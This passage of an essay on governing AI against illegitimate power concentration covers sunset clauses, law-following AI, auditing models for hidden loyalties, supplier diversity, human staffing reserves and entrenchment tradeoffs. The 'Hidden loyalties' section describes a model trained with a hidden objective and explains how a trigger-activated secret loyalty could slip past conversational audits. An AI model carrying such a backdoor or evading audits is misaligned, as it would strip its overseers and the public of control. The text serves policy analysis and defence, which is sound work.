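Sunset clauses are even less of an obstacle to a determined ruler. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. The Reichstag, by then an assembly of Nazis, renewed it in 1937 and 1939. Sunset clauses therefore work when powers would otherwise continue through inertia or when government is divided, but they offer little protection once the incumbent controls the body that votes on renewal.

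Britain used the same method to keep control of its army. From 1689, parliament passed the laws on military discipline for limited periods, usually a year, so a king who stopped summoning parliament would have lost the legal means to punish mutineers. A similar law today could let the authority of police or military AI lapse unless parliament renewed it. Engineers might also design the machines to stop working unless parliament issued a new digital key, though the people who maintained them might be able to remove the lock.

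Agreements between companies or countries could also be set to expire. If two governments asked an AGI to enforce a treaty, a ten-year limit would force them to reconsider the terms while both still had some bargaining power. But if one side expected to be much stronger by then, it would have little reason to renew a treaty that restrained it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to break the law, and a ruler who replaces them with obedient machines removes that check. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed in a 2025 law review article that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person they work for tells them to. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, who described how AI could enable a coup, also want AI in government to follow the law instead of any one person.

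If a president ordered an automated police force to detain ten members of parliament an hour before they voted on his impeachment, a system built to obey him would detain them. A law-following system would check for a valid warrant, find none and refuse. The threat of dismissal, which might sway a human officer, would not affect it.

An AI system designed to follow the law faces harder cases when the law is in dispute. A president might issue an emergency decree that his lawyers consider valid and the opposition does not. The system could wait for a judge to rule, but then the outcome depends on who appoints the judges. If it decides for itself, an unelected machine becomes the final interpreter of the constitution. In Germany in 1933, such a system might well have accepted the Enabling Act, even though the government had kept the Communist deputies from voting on it.

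Anthropic's constitution goes beyond the law by instructing the company's Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This is an early example of a developer adopting part of the idea. But Hall's criticism applies, since the company could rewrite the document, and the document does not cover other developers' models, which a government might use instead.

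### Hidden loyalties and rival suppliers

A promise that an AI system follows the law means little if someone has secretly trained the system to obey them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, failed. An auditor who relied on a government's or company's demonstration would be in a similar position.

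Conversation alone is a poor way to test an AI system for a secret loyalty, because the loyalty might affect its behavior only after a particular signal. If one test question in a million contained the signal, an auditor who asked 100,000 questions would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Inspecting the training data could be far more efficient, but it requires a developer to hand over valuable secrets and a government to let outsiders examine its military systems.

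Buying from several suppliers limits the damage when an audit misses a secret loyalty. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance of having built one in, a government that relies on one company to supply its whole army has a 5% chance of losing control of all of it. If each company supplies a quarter, the chance that at least one quarter is compromised rises to about 19%, but the chance that all four are is less than one in 100,000. The benefit shrinks if the companies use the same data, chips or underlying model.

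US government guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to avoid depending on a single AI vendor, but it does not stop an administration from choosing among vendors for political reasons. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court. Because the government had several suppliers, one could refuse without cutting off the government's access to AI, but that supplier was also easier to replace.

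Giving other institutions the same access to AI as the executive addresses a different imbalance. If only the executive had highly capable AI, it could draft a 2,000-page bill overnight, and parliament would have no realistic way to find the clause that mattered. A parliamentary office, the courts and the opposition parties could check the bill if they had systems of similar quality. Anthropic's $1 offer to the US government included Congress and the courts, but it was not a right to equal access. Such a right would also have to cover opposition parties and remain in place if the company changed its prices.

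Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous system. Parliament and the courts can use AI to read a budget without having a model that can design weapons, so a government could share most abilities and restrict a few. But the executive would then have an incentive to restrict as many as possible by classifying them as dangerous.

### People who can take over

All of these safeguards depend on somebody being able to run the country after a system is switched off. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, the workforce could grow by only 15% a year once managers decided to rebuild it. To return to full strength within a four-year parliamentary term, the agency would have to keep at least 57% of its caseworkers. That would be expensive, and a finance minister would see hundreds of people doing work that a machine could do for less.

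The agency might avoid some of this loss by keeping its experienced staff on the hardest claims, rotating them through the simple ones, and switching the system off for a week each year to find out what breaks. It could also pay former caseworkers to remain in a reserve, as armies do with former soldiers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can override or stop them, although most of these duties did not yet apply in October 2026. An agency that stopped its system would still need enough caseworkers to take over the work immediately.

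Human staffing is the easiest safeguard to lose, because an incumbent can weaken it without repealing anything, by leaving vacancies unfilled and blaming the budget. If the government published the number of decisions that staff still make without AI, parliament could at least see the decline while there was time to reverse it.

### What a safeguard also entrenches

Safeguards strong enough to stop an autocrat from changing the rules can also stop everyone else from changing them. Article V of the US Constitution protected the slave trade only for a limited period, but it guarantees indefinitely that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California now has more than 65 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. The founders needed this bargain to create the union, and Americans today have no ordinary way to revise it.

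Germany's postwar Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democratic government, and the country's Constitutional Court can ban parties that seek to overthrow the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Defenders can point to more than seven decades of stable democracy. Critics can reply that the state has limited voters' choices to protect their right to choose, and that a less scrupulous government could use a similar power against ordinary opponents.

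Written constitutional limits can also fail. The constitution of Honduras banned presidential re-election and declared the ban unamendable. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017. An AGI that enforced the original text would have stopped him, but it would also have stopped an honest president whom nearly every Honduran wanted to keep.

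Supermajority requirements have the same double effect. A two-thirds rule would stop a party with 60% of the seats from giving an AI system command of the police, but if the system already had that command, the rule would also stop a reforming party with 60% from taking it away. Orbán's party had put many of its policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. Magyar's party won enough seats in 2026 to change those laws, but with 65% of the seats it would have had to govern under them.

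One solution is to use different voting thresholds for powers and for restraints. An ordinary majority could withdraw an AI system's authority at any time, but it would take a much larger majority to extend that authority or to weaken the rule that the system must follow the law. This favours reversal and seems the best available compromise in most cases. But some institutions are both a power and a restraint. A court, for example, can strike down an autocrat's decree or a democratic reform, so politicians would fight over which threshold applied to it.

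The safeguards would also be useful to dictators. An autocrat has good reason to audit his robot guards for hidden loyalties and to buy them from rival suppliers so that no single company can depose him. Machines designed to follow the law would obey him if he decides what the law is. These measures can protect elections only if a country adopts them while it still holds elections that the government can lose.

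Delaying dangerous changes to the law may be safer than prohibiting them. Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. An AI system that ran the police or the army could follow a similar rule. If a new law postponed elections or removed the system's own limits, the system would refuse to act on it until voters had elected a new parliament. This delay could not keep a rule in force against the public's lasting wishes, but it would give voters time to remove a government that had tried to make itself permanent.
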